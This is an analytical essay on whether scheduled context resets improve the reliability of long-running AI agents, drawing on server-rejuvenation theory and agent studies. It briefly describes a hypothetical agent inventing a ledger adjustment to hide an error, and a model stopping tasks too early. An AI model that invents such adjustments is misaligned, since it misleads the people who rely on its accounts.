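Dohi and colleagues later allowed the waiting times to follow any distribution. They assumed that the operator can tell when the program enters the failure-probable state and times the restart from that moment. If the failure rate rises from then on and repairs are slower and more expensive than restarts, a single best delay may exist. If the rate is constant, as Huang and colleagues assumed, the best choice is to restart immediately or never. *Analysis of software rejuvenation using Markov regenerative stochastic petri net* (Garg, Telek and colleagues, 1995) covers the harder case, in which the operator cannot see the program's state and restarts it at fixed intervals. An agent's operator usually cannot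 see the agent's state either.

Trivedi and Vaidyanathan applied the four-state idea to clusters of servers. They assumed that a server stays robust for 240 hours on average and failure-prone for another 720, and that a repair takes 30 minutes and a restart 10. Under these assumptions, restarting a single server on a fixed schedule would not increase its uptime. Its hazard levels off at 1/720 per hour, which is 1.33 times its average failure rate and below the threshold r/(r − c) of 1.5. Scheduled restarts help a cluster with a spare server more, because the spare covers for a server that is restarting and an outage of the whole system takes four hours to repair. They calculated that the best interval for such clusters was 100 hours, which reduced downtime by 26%.

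Operators of the Patriot missile system had no schedule for restarting it. Its software accumulated numerical errors as it ran, which made its targeting less accurate and led to a failure in which people died. According to Trivedi and Vaidyanathan, troops were warned about "very long" running times but were not told how long that was, or that switching the computer off and on every eight hours would help.

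### How far the analogy with agents goes

The formulas for ageing servers carry over to agents because both build up state that can make a failure more likely, a restart clears at least some of it, and a planned interruption can be shorter than an unplanned one. The handoff also has a classical counterpart in the checkpoint, a saved copy of a program's state from which it can resume. Garg, Huang and colleagues combined checkpoints with planned restarts in *Minimizing Completion Time of a Program by Checkpointing and Rejuvenation*.

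However, a checkpoint stores exact data, while a handoff is usually a summary a model writes from a context that may contain mistakes. A server also loses little of value when it restarts, since leaked memory and stale file locks are useless, but a reset removes an agent's understanding of the task along with the errors in its context. For this reason, a is likely to matter more for agents than for most servers, and c includes time spent relearning what the agent knew in the previous session.

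The constant r is another simplification. If a failure spoils all the work since the last reset, the loss grows with the interval. For the illustrative agent, the share of time spent on work the operator can keep then peaks at 89.9%, with an interval of about an hour and a half. Without resets, this share would be zero, because every session would end in a failure that wiped out its work.

Huang and colleagues recommend restarting a server when it is least busy, so that the downtime does less harm. An agent on a continuous job may have no idle period. Its harness could do as the cluster does and prepare the new session while the old one is still working, but the handoff would then leave out whatever the old session did in the meantime.

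Servers and agents differ most in the evidence that their hazard rises over time. Engineers can often watch a server age. On one UNIX workstation that Trivedi and Vaidyanathan discuss, free memory shrank over about 53 days. Guo and colleagues show that the memory and processor use of a monitoring program at Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, grew steadily over fifteen days. A resource that is running out is a reason to expect more failures later, although neither trend is a measured hazard, and Dohi and colleagues caution that nobody had validated the Weibull model for software ageing. A harness can count the tokens in an agent's context just as easily, but it has no comparable way to measure how many false statements the context contains.

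Makabe and Morimura concluded that a machine whose failure rate falls with age should always be repaired and never overhauled, but remarked that such a machine perhaps does not exist in practice. For agents, a falling failure rate is a serious possibility, given the estimates of k near 0.6 that Ord accepts. Those estimates are in human working time, so they do not settle the question, but they are a good reason not to borrow the assumption of a rising failure rate from server maintenance.

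The programs that agents write can also age. *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications* (2026) examines services written by language models, and in earlier experiments by the same researchers, the main symptom was growing memory use. If an agent runs such a service, resetting the agent's context doesn't restart the service and its memory use keeps growing, so the service needs its own restart schedule.

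Applying the formulas to a real agent requires measuring c, r and a for its harness. The time a reset takes is easy to log, but measuring the other two requires recognising failures and tracing them to a cause. Zhu and colleagues point out that there is still no established way to measure how the reliability of long-lived agents declines after deployment.

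## Whether failure risk grows within a run

Scheduled resets can prevent failures only if an agent that has been working for hours is more likely to go wrong in the next hour than one that has just started. Measuring this directly requires following runs that have not yet failed and recording when each one first does. Most studies take easier measurements, such as the accuracy of every step, including steps after a run has already gone wrong, or the difference in success rates between short and long tasks.

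Both measures can get worse even when the hazard is constant. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of error at each step until its first error, and then gets every later step wrong. Over a 30-step run, its average accuracy falls from 76% in the first ten steps to 27% in the last ten. A reset would not make the first error less likely, because a new session also faces a 5% risk at each step.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

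Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task whose only difficulty is its length. The model receives a dictionary that assigns whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On each turn, it gets one word and has to look up the word's number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The model doesn't have to plan or recall any facts.

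Sinha and colleagues marked a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. An early mistake therefore counts only once. If accuracy falls on later turns, the model must be making new mistakes more often.

The tests covered Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of completing a run without a mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns, and accuracy on individual turns declined as the runs went on.

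The decline could come from the growing length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest it occurs because models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and another wrong answer is a likely continuation of a series of wrong answers.

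The test with a fully correct history comes close to measuring the hazard, because it gives the error rate at turn 100 for a run with no earlier mistakes. Three much larger models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were still almost perfect at that turn. Resetting them after 100 correct turns would have gained very little. But errors in the history made all three less accurate, so a reset could have helped a run that already contained mistakes.

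Whether self-conditioning makes the hazard rise depends on what counts as a failure. If one wrong total ruins the job, self-conditioning begins only after the job has failed, so it can't raise the hazard. But in many tasks, an agent can make a small error and still succeed. Older runs are more likely to contain such errors, and if these errors make a serious failure more likely, the hazard rises with the run's age.

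For example, suppose an agent makes its first small error at a rate of 0.1 per hour. It fails at a rate of 0.01 per hour while its context is clean and 0.20 per hour once the context contains an error. These rates are constant, but the hazard among surviving runs rises from 0.01 per hour at the start to about 0.06 after five hours and 0.09 after ten, and levels off at 0.11. The chance of surviving 24 hours is 14% without resets and 54% if resets every two hours remove every error. Huang and colleagues used essentially the same model for ageing servers, with a "failure probable" state in place of the contaminated context.

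Sinha and colleagues tried to limit the effect of old errors by showing the model only its most recent turns. Gemma3 12B kept going longer as they shortened this history. The method resembles a reset after every turn, with the last few answers as the handoff. It suits this task unusually well because the latest total is all the model needs from the past. Telling models to check their earlier answers worked less well. It helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text used up their context window sooner, and the Qwen3 models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

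Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 thinking models, which reason at length before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Training that rewards correct results may make a model less likely to continue a pattern of errors. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works through each turn afresh. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models did not refer back to their old answers.

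This weakens but doesn't remove the case for resetting agents built on thinking models. A model adding numbers needs only the last total from its earlier work, but an agent repairing a program has to rely on its earlier conclusions about what is broken. If one of those conclusions is false, careful reasoning can still lead to the wrong repair.

There is some evidence of similar behaviour in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs that other researchers had annotated, and found that agents repeated or built on their own mistakes in about 20% of failures on GAIA (a set of questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (a text simulation of household tasks). The pattern is therefore common among failures, but measuring how much it raises the risk of failing would require a comparison with successful runs, some of which may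 also have contained repeated mistakes.

### Longer chains of steps

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* also tests whether a shorter context helps, and reaches the opposite result. It covers nine models, from one with 1.2 billion parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, including the commercial models GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. In three of its tasks, the model tracks account balances, follows a variable through a series of changes, or applies a series of edits to a short text. In one condition the model receives the full history, and in another it receives only recent turns and a carried-over record of the current state.

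The odds of success fell faster with the shortened history, where each doubling of the number of steps multiplied them by 0.50, compared with about 0.64 with the full history. The shortened history probably left out something the model needed, such as its own earlier reasoning. Neither condition involved a reset, but the result suggests that a reset can raise the hazard if the new session depends on text that the handoff leaves out.

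The study also concludes that the hazard rises within a run, because average accuracy on individual steps fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. This is weak evidence because the average includes steps taken after a run's first error, and agents in the study rarely recovered from errors. Accuracy would therefore fall even with a constant hazard, as in the example of the 5% risk.

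Success rates at different task lengths are more informative, because longer versions of each task repeat the same kind of step. A constant hazard would make success fall geometrically with the number of steps, and this pattern fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success stayed high up to a certain length and then dropped sharply, as it would if the hazard rose.

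Success rates dropped most sharply in a fourth task, where the agent uses a tool to follow a hidden chain from one point to the next. If the hazard is constant, the success rate at 16 steps should be the square of the rate at eight. Three of the nine models failed every run at both lengths, and the results for the other six are below.

| Model | Success at 8 steps | Expected at 16 steps with a constant hazard | Success at 16 steps |
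|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87% | 76% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67% | 45% | 27% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67% | 45% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20% | 4% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% | 2% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7% | less than 1% | 13% |

The three models that did best at eight steps all did worse at 16 than a constant hazard would predict. A perfect reset after eight steps would raise their 16-step success rates to the predicted level, because each half of the chain would then have the same failure risk as a fresh eight-step run. For Qwen2.5-72B, the rate would rise from 13% to 76%.

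The other three models show the opposite pattern, but small samples could explain it. The success rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 runs per model at each length, so the apparent improvement of Qwen2.5-7B from 13% to 33% would be a difference of three runs. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for Qwen2.5-72B's drop from about 13 successes to two. But these are old or small models, and 16 steps take an agent minutes, so the table provides little evidence about the hazard after a day of work.

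Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten open models on 396 more realistic tasks in programming, web research and document processing, for a total of 23,392 runs. They grouped the tasks by how long they expected a person to take. With a standard harness, average success fell from 76.3% on tasks of up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks of two hours or more.

Khanal and colleagues argue that as tasks got longer, success fell faster than a constant risk per step would predict. Qwen3 30B, for instance, completed 75.8% of the short tasks and 22.2% of those that take a person between half an hour and two hours. They calculate that with a constant risk it would have completed 33.0% of the longer tasks, but they assume those tasks are four times as long as the short ones.

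The conclusion reverses if task length is measured in human time, because the longer tasks take a person at least six times as long as the short ones. DeepSeek-V3 completed 92.9% of the short tasks. The longest group takes a person at least 24 times as long, so a constant hazard per human hour would reduce the model's success rate on that group to 17% or less. It completed 79.8%. The same experiment can therefore suggest a rising or a falling hazard, depending on the measure of task length.

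Neither measure records how long a run has lasted. Khanal and colleagues found that document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while programming tasks that take a person the same time need 15 to 25. Longer tasks can also be harder from the start. GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first part of the task in 1% of its runs on short tasks and 25% of its runs on the longest ones. Khanal and colleagues interpret this as a sign that errors lead to further errors, but many of these runs must have gone wrong before they had built up much history, and a context reset does not help an agent that cannot get started.

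Khanal and colleagues also tried to detect when an agent's behaviour breaks down, which they call a "meltdown". They found meltdowns in 4% of DeepSeek-V3's runs on short tasks and 19% of its runs on the longest tasks, typically around step 17. They suggested resetting the context in response but did not test this. A longer run has more chances to break down, so the higher share of runs with meltdowns does not show that the risk per step increases.

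The method for detecting meltdowns is also doubtful. It measures the entropy, or variety, of the last five tool calls and reports a meltdown when this exceeds 1.711 bits, which requires at least four different tools. An agent could easily use four tools in ordinary work, whereas an agent stuck repeating one call would have an entropy of zero. This may explain why two of the most successful models had the highest meltdown rates.

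### Context anxiety

Anthropic found context resets essential with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and unnecessary with the next model. It observed that its models tended to lose coherence on long tasks as the context window filled. Sonnet 4.5 also began to wrap up its work too early as it neared what it took to be the window's limit, a problem the company calls context anxiety. Compaction did not solve this, because the agent continued in the same session and could still behave as if it were running out of room. Starting a new session did solve it, so Anthropic built resets into its harness for long coding tasks.

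When Anthropic used the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, it found that the model no longer wrapped up early and the resets had become "dead weight". In its other account, Anthropic wrote slightly more cautiously that the new model "largely removed" the behaviour. Anthropic then let the agent work in one continuous session and relied on automatic compaction to keep the context within its limit.

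If stopping early counts as a failure, context anxiety produces a hazard that stays low for most of the session and rises steeply near the end. The best time for a reset is then just before the rise, since resetting sooner brings no benefit. Tokens would also be a better measure than hours for timing the reset, because an agent that reads long files reaches the context limit much sooner than one that waits for tests to finish.

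Anthropic's account is limited as evidence because it comes from the developer of both models and gives no failure rates, number of runs or controlled comparison with and without resets. The harness without resets also had a separate agent that tested the work and sent it back with criticism. That agent could have caught errors that would otherwise have built up, and compaction was still shortening the context. The account therefore supports only the conclusion that, for Opus 4.5 and this kind of work, full resets added too little to be worth using.

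Newer agents may still need resets. Cloos and colleagues found that hourly resets helped their island agents even though the harness already used compaction. Those agents ran for thirty hours without an assigned task, while Anthropic's agents spent several hours building applications from a specification. An agent with a clear next step may be less likely to drift into idling.

The hazard depends on the combination of model, harness and work, so replacing one Claude model with the next can change its shape completely. If an operator needs about fifty failures to estimate the best reset interval, as in the simulations by Dohi and colleagues, a new model may arrive before the estimate is ready.

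### Evidence for a constant or falling hazard

The main evidence against a rising hazard comes from METR, a research organisation that times people on tasks and records how often AI agents succeed at the same tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* uses METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person 59 minutes and an 80% success rate on tasks that take 15 minutes.

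The second length is about 0.25 times the first. A constant hazard predicts 0.32, and Ord considers the difference small enough given the noise in the data. Under a Weibull model, a ratio of 0.25 would mean a k of about 0.8 and so a slowly falling hazard. Ord presented the constant hazard as a simple starting point that fitted roughly as well as METR's own curve.

A Weibull refit of METR's data in January 2026 put k below 1 for every model. The estimates were between about 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for humans. Ord found it persuasive that all the estimates were below 1, and he now thinks the hazard probably declines.

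However, the Weibull model fitted the data no better than METR's logistic curve. Each fitted better for seven of the AI models. The two curves nearly coincide for tasks of medium difficulty and differ where there is little data. According to Ord, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time is about twenty times shorter under the Weibull model than under the logistic curve. A value of k estimated from such data is therefore uncertain even as a description of METR's tasks.

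The fits are also becoming outdated. The longest 50% time horizon METR has measured has risen from 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR (2026) warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

The human results show why a falling hazard is hard to interpret. People had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate at 12 hours, eight times as long, would be 0.5^8, or 0.4%. The observed rate was above 20%. Ord gives the prediction as 6.25%, which is the figure for six hours, so the gap is larger than he states. One possible reason for the gap is that people notice and correct their mistakes. Another, which Ord also raises, is that the results combine people of different ability, and the average of several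 exponential curves falls more slowly than a single one.

### Are fresh agents worse?

According to the forum argument about long plans, ten fresh agents would do worse than a single agent, with a 2.6% chance of completing a 160-hour plan compared with 16.1%. This follows only if k is below 1 within each run.

The argument is hard to reconcile with its own explanation of why agents fail, which is that the context fills with irrelevant material, the model attends to the context less precisely, and early mistakes remain uncorrected. All of these would make an agent more likely to fail as a run continues, whereas a k below 1 means that the risk of failure falls.

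The weakest step is treating METR's figures as if they described the age of a run. METR compared success on different tasks, and the hours are how long a person would need for each task. It did not follow agents through a 160-hour task and record how their failure rate changed between hour 16 and hour 160.

Let S(t, d) be the probability that an agent working on a task of length d is still on course when it has completed t hours' worth of the task. METR observes whether agents finish, which gives S(d, d) for many tasks of different lengths. The hazard that matters for resets is the rate at which S(t, d) falls as t increases with d fixed. METR's data give only the end point of each of these curves, which doesn't determine how the curve falls before that point.

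For example, suppose that the cumulative hazard within a task is

H(t, d) = (d/λ)^0.7 × (t/d)²,

where λ is a time scale. At the end of a task, t equals d, so the total is (d/λ)^0.7. Anyone who fitted a Weibull curve to the success rates of tasks of different lengths would find a k of 0.7. Yet within every task the hazard rises in proportion to t, as it does for an agent with a k of 2.

If λ gives the single agent the same 16.1% chance of completing the 160-hour plan, its cumulative hazard is about 1.83. Ten fresh agents with perfect handoffs would each face a hundredth of that hazard, or a tenth in total, so their chance of completing the plan would be 83%, compared with 2.6% in the forum argument. METR's data fit both calculations equally well.

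This example is invented, and there is no evidence that agents follow this formula. It shows only that resets could be very useful even if k is 0.7 across tasks. The same data could also occur if resets made no difference, since the tasks may differ in difficulty, like the easy and hard jobs discussed earlier.

The pooled hazard can fall even when no run becomes safer and resets have no effect. For example, if half of an agent's tasks have a constant hazard of 0.20 per hour and the other half 0.02, the pooled hazard falls from 0.11 to 0.046 per hour over ten hours.

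In general, when runs differ in their hazards,

slope of the pooled hazard = average slope within runs − variance of the hazard between runs,

where both terms on the right refer to runs that have survived so far. In the example, the slope within runs is zero and the variance at the start is 0.0081, so the pooled hazard begins to fall at 0.0081 per hour for every hour that passes.

Because a variance cannot be negative, differences between runs can make the pooled hazard fall but not rise. A pooled hazard that rises with age is therefore good evidence that the surviving runs are getting riskier on average. If it falls instead, the risk within each run may be falling, constant, or even rising too slowly to offset the loss of riskier runs.

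An operator can tell these cases apart by running the same task several times from the same starting point. In the example, if a task's first run survives ten hours, the task is probably easy, and a second run has a 72% chance of surviving as long. If the first run fails before then, the chance is 25%. If all tasks were equally difficult and the hazard fell within each run, the chance would be 48% whether or not the first run survived. Only a hazard that falls within each run would be a reliability reason to avoid resets.

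## Resets that leave part of the accumulated state in place

A rising hazard is a reason to reset an agent only if the reset removes whatever made the hazard rise. The renewal model assumes that a reset removes all accumulated state and that cycles are independent. Both assumptions are doubtful because the agent's notes and its changes to the environment remain when the next session starts.

### What the next session inherits

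A mistake can stay in an agent's notes even after the agent has seen evidence against it. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an agent that was in a kitchen with an empty metal pot, but whose memory listed its location as a bathroom and the pot's contents as an unknown substance. An update corrected the location but kept the false claim about the pot. That claim remained through further updates, although the agent repeatedly observed that the pot was empty. The location also later became wrong again. A new session that received one of these memories as its handoff would have started with a false belief.

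A codebase accumulates a different kind of damage, and an agent with an empty context would still have to build on the damaged code. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) tests coding agents on 36 problems that require them to keep extending their own earlier code. No agent solved any problem from start to finish, and the best one solved 14.8% of the 196 intermediate checkpoints. The code became more redundant and its complexity more concentrated as the agents continued, and both happened faster than in a sample of existing Python repositories. Changes to the prompt improved the initial code but did not stop the decline.

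Errors in a ledger carry forward because each month's closing balance is the next month's opening balance. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*, the New York research team Penrose Labs tested whether popular models could close the books of a real business. Suppose an agent doing this work enters a $5,000 payment twice in January. A reset in February clears the context in which it made the mistake, but the cash balance is still $5,000 too low. If the agent then invents an adjustment in the new session to make the books match the bank statement, the ledger contains two errors.

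Promises to other people also outlast a reset, and they can cause trouble even when making them was not a mistake. Suppose an agent organising a conference tells a caterer on Monday that it will confirm the number of guests by Friday. After a reset on Wednesday, the caterer is still waiting for an answer, and if the handoff doesn't mention the promise, the new session will probably break it.

### Virtual age

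Reliability theory uses virtual age to describe repairs that remove only part of the damage, as Lindqvist (2006) explains in *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems*. A system with virtual age v behaves like a new system that has reached age v without failing, so after another t hours its hazard is h(v + t). Virtual age increases at the same rate as clock time between repairs and changes abruptly at each repair, and a perfect reset takes it back to zero.

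Masaaki Kijima proposed two models of how far a repair after a failure lowers a system's virtual age. In their simplest form, both use a restoration factor, q, which is 0 if the repair makes the system as good as new and 1 if it makes no improvement. *A general approach to optimal imperfect maintenance activities of a repairable equipment* (2024) applies the same two ideas to scheduled maintenance with a Weibull hazard, which is closer to periodically resetting an agent's context.

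In a type I model, each reset removes part of the damage from the latest cycle, and all older damage stays. The virtual age just after reset number n is

v(n) = v(n − 1) + qτ = nqτ.

In a type II model, each reset removes the same share of all damage, old and new:

v(n) = q × (v(n − 1) + τ).

*On the Decreasing Failure Rate property for general counting process* (2012) gives the type II formula in this form, but the labels are not always reliable. *Stochastic comparisons of imperfect maintenance models for a gamma deteriorating system* (2024) describes its model as Kijima's type II, although each repair removes only part of the age gained since the previous repair, which is the type I rule.

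A codebase or ledger is closer to type I, because clearing the context does not correct mistakes the agent saved in earlier cycles. Notes also follow type I if the agent only adds to them. They come closer to type II if the agent reviews the whole file before every reset and corrects the same share of old errors as of new ones.

Suppose the harness resets the illustrative agent every two hours and q is 0.2, so 20% of the relevant damage remains. A cycle that starts at virtual age v adds H(v + τ) − H(v) to the cumulative hazard. Over the 12 cycles in a day, the total is 1.536 under type I and 0.695 under type II, compared with 0.48 for perfect resets.

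| | Perfect resets | Type II, q = 0.2 | Type I, q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual age after the first reset | 0 | 0.4 hours | 0.4 hours |
| Virtual age after the 11th reset | 0 | 0.5 hours | 4.4 hours |
| Highest hazard on the first day (per hour) | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.128 |
| Highest hazard in the first week (per hour) | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.704 |
| Chance of surviving 24 hours | 61.9% | 49.9% | 21.5% |
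| Chance of surviving three days | 23.7% | 11.8% | 0.001% |

Under type II, the virtual age after a reset settles at qτ/(1 − q), which is half an hour in this example, because each reset then removes as much age as a cycle adds. The hazard still follows a sawtooth with a fixed maximum, but its average rises from 0.02 to 0.03 per hour. The operator could bring the average back to 0.02 by resetting the agent every 80 minutes, if q stayed the same.

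Under type I, the virtual age grows without limit, by 12 minutes for every hour the agent works. If the hazard keeps rising with age, resets slow that rise but no longer cap the hazard.

Shorter intervals don't solve this problem. When k is 2, the cumulative hazard under type I is q times the renewal model's total without resets plus (1 − q) times its total with perfect resets. For the 24-hour job, this is 0.2 × 5.76 + 0.8 × 0.48, or 1.536. A shorter interval reduces only the 0.48, so even with continuous resets, the agent's chance of surviving the day would not exceed 31.6%.

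Restoring the ceiling on the hazard requires a separate process that repairs old damage, such as a code review or a check of the ledger against bank records. If this process removed all the leftover damage once a day, the hazard of the type I agent would never rise above 0.128 per hour. The reset schedule would then matter less than how thorough the daily repair was.

As Lindqvist points out, virtual age makes no difference if the hazard is constant. If the hazard falls with age, leftover age is an advantage.

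A reset can also make things worse. *G1-Renewal Process as Repairable System Model* (2010) uses values of q above 1 for "worse-than-old" repairs, which leave the system in poorer condition than before. This could happen to an agent if it recorded a guess in the handoff as fact. The old context might have shown that it was a guess, but after the reset the agent would have no reason to doubt it.

According to the same work, a restoration factor of this kind cannot represent a repair that leaves a system better than new. This is a serious limitation for agents, because their notes may contain useful knowledge as well as errors.

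### Thirty sessions on an island

The island study by Cloos and colleagues (October 2026) provides evidence of both effects. Its thirteen main agents all used Claude Opus 4.7 and started with identical files, and nobody intervened during their thirty hourly sessions.

Cloos and colleagues introduced the resets to keep the agents active, and expect such measures to become unnecessary as agents get better at long tasks. They gave no failure rates with and without resets when explaining the choice, so the size of the benefit is unclear from their account. The cause of the benefit is also uncertain, because the island was restored every hour. An agent that had run out of things to do received an empty context and a tidy set of objects at the same time, and either could have prompted it to start something new.

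Despite the resets, agents 11 and 12 had periods when they took no action and answered each automatic request to continue with little more than a full stop. In the transcripts, these periods were often described as deliberate rests.

The agents' files grew steadily, partly because the agents were told to add new entries to the record of events and never delete old ones. For the knowledge file, they were told to rewrite disproved beliefs immediately, delete refuted guesses and merge overlapping sections, but they still rarely deleted anything. A false entry in that file reached every later session until the agent corrected it.

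To test whether the notes were useful, Cloos and colleagues compared the thirteen experienced agents with thirteen new ones with empty memory files. Each agent had one hour on a fresh island to pursue a stated goal. The Spire in the results below is the highest point on the island.

| | Agents with 30 hours of notes | New agents |
|---|---|---|
| Built more than two five-block towers | 8 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
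| Most five-block towers built by one agent | 16 | 6 |
| Average number of objects placed on the Spire | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Failed to throw a block onto the Spire | 3 of 13 | more than half |

On these three goals, sessions that began with thirty hours of notes generally did better than first sessions. In maintenance terms, the agents were better than new. On a fourth goal, building the tallest tower, the two groups did about equally well, but two agents with notes built towers of only four blocks, shorter than any new agent's.

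Cloos and colleagues then edited the notes of three agents to test which entries caused these differences. For each agent, they erased every mention of one technique or belief and ran the edited and unedited versions five times on each goal.

Agent 2 had discovered that throwing the rock hard enough creates extra blocks. Without the entry recording this, its average fell from six five-block towers to two, the most that the island's original twelve blocks allow. Its results on the other three goals did not change.

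Agent 7's notes contained a false belief that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. The agent built significantly taller towers after Cloos and colleagues removed this belief. Both versions used the same model and started with an empty context, so the difference came from the notes. A context reset would have left the false belief in the notes.

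The third case shows that a correct note can also do harm. Agent 1 had learned to jump before throwing, which sends a block much higher. Without this technique, it needed 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire. But when it could use any method, it placed more objects there without the technique, probably because it went back to carrying them up, which was slower but more reliable.

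Agent 12 shows how a false belief can prevent its own correction. Its notes listed as "verified" that a jump lifts the body only about two centimetres, and advised against wasting time on climbing. Other agents regularly jumped onto the island's platforms, but Agent 12 never stood on one in its thirty hours or in the later tests. Cloos and colleagues did not edit this agent's notes, so they did not show directly that the belief kept it off the platforms, but the advice discouraged the experiment that would have disproved the belief.

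Agent 10 did correct one of its mistakes. It recorded that it had juggled two blocks for ten cycles, and built a monument to mark it. It then tried fifty cycles and finished in 2.4 seconds, which was obviously impossible because a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to come down. This result led the agent to realise that it had been catching the blocks immediately after releasing them, and it cancelled the record.

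The editing experiments cover only three agents, which Cloos and colleagues selected. The five runs of each version test the same set of notes, so they do not show how often agents acquire harmful beliefs. The study also provides no evidence about damage to the environment, because the harness restored the island every hour. In a company's deployment, without that restoration, the ring would have stayed at the bottom of the sea.

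### Errors that persist in memory

*MemDoctor* (2026) tracked memory errors more systematically, by inserting them into the memory of a model that handles both images and text and checking whether they reached its final answer. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of the false values and 65% of the omissions remained. The false values raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points over a control, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the altered record.

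False values raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when the memory contained nothing else relevant, but by 10 points when other records or saved images still supported the correct answer. A handoff that keeps the original evidence next to each conclusion may therefore be safer than one that keeps the conclusion alone. These results come from 20 scenes and one model, and the 80% describes survival through a dialogue without a reset, so it is not an estimate of q.

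An error is especially persistent if it changes what the agent does next. *Belief Memory* (2026) gives the example of an agent that calls an external service several times, receives no reply and records that the service has failed. In later sessions, the agent avoids the service and never finds out that it works again. *Belief Memory* proposes recording several possible explanations, each with a probability. An agent that thought it might have sent too many requests would have a reason to try again later, and could revise the probabilities after seeing the result.

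Deleting a false entry may not be enough either. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a process they call error reproduction. An agent stores a mistaken rule and follows it in a later task, so the record of that task contains the mistaken actions. When the agent draws lessons from the record, it may arrive at the same rule again, even if someone has deleted the original. For a long-running agent, the record could be a log of old sessions or code it wrote while following the rule.

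Wang and colleagues tested a design that reduces this risk. Their agents kept records of past attempts and outcomes, but wrote rules and summaries only for the current task and discarded them afterwards. The tests used two models on ALFWorld and WebShop, the simulated household and shopping tasks. After ten rounds of experience, the agents attempted tasks they had not practiced on.

| Model and task | Success when the agent discarded its rules | Success when it stored them |
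|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding the rules helped in all four cases, but by very different amounts. On household tasks, it doubled Llama-4-Scout's success rate and raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's by about three points.

Despite these results, an agent that restarts may still benefit from keeping some memory. In a wider comparison of three models on three sets of tasks, ReAct, a standard agent design that carries no memory from one task to the next, succeeded about 41% of the time on average. Agents that stored only rules summarising past attempts averaged 49.0%, and agents that stored only records of the attempts averaged 53.5%.

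AutoRefine, a method that scores and prunes stored material, did better than plain storage of rules in one of six comparisons, equalled it in one and did worse in four. It also changes how the agent retrieves and writes rules, so pruning may not have caused the worse results. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that pruning before each reset will produce the type II pattern.

Wang and colleagues found an association between faulty rules and the rules that agents wrote later. This is consistent with agents reproducing earlier errors, but it does not prove that the faulty rules caused the later ones. They also do not claim that memory inevitably gets worse. Their agents moved from one short task to another, whereas a reset interrupts a single long job. But a handoff also contains conclusions and records, and the findings support letting each new session check the conclusions against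 the records.

### Failures that repeat across cycles

The formula S(τ)^n for the chance of surviving n cycles depends on the cycles being independent. Clearing the context does not guarantee independence, because successive sessions use the same model and usually the same notes and environment. If a repository contains a test script that reports success when tests have failed, every new session that relies on it will make the same mistake.

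The island runs contain a harmless example of dependence between sessions. All thirteen agents began in the same way and kept only their files through the hourly resets, but their activities soon diverged. Agent 12 drew a figure on the ground in 25 consecutive sessions. It started each session by reading its list of the shapes it had already made, then chose a new one. Anyone who had seen one session could have predicted the next quite well.

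Reliability models often assume independence on the grounds that each session starts fresh. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) treats starting a new chat, which has no memory of earlier ones, as resetting the model. This is reasonable for separate questions, but an agent that resumes its own work needs some state passed on from the earlier session.

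Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, study reliability when context carries over between tasks. They use a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved condition can change at random from one task to the next and each condition has its own success rate. In tests with Claude and OpenAI models on four datasets, they found that ignoring the dependence between tasks may lead to overconfident estimates of reliability. A run of successes is weaker evidence of reliability if all of them could have come from a single period in a condition with a high success rate.

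The same model can describe an agent whose notes carry over between cycles. Suppose a cycle has a 2% chance of failure while the notes are accurate. Each reset has a 5% chance of adding a false belief to the notes. The belief then stays there and raises the chance of failure to 30% in every later cycle. An operator who measured only first cycles would find a survival rate of 98% and predict a 78% chance of completing 12 cycles. The actual chance is 51%, because the risk per cycle among agents that have not yet failed rises from 2% to almost 7%.

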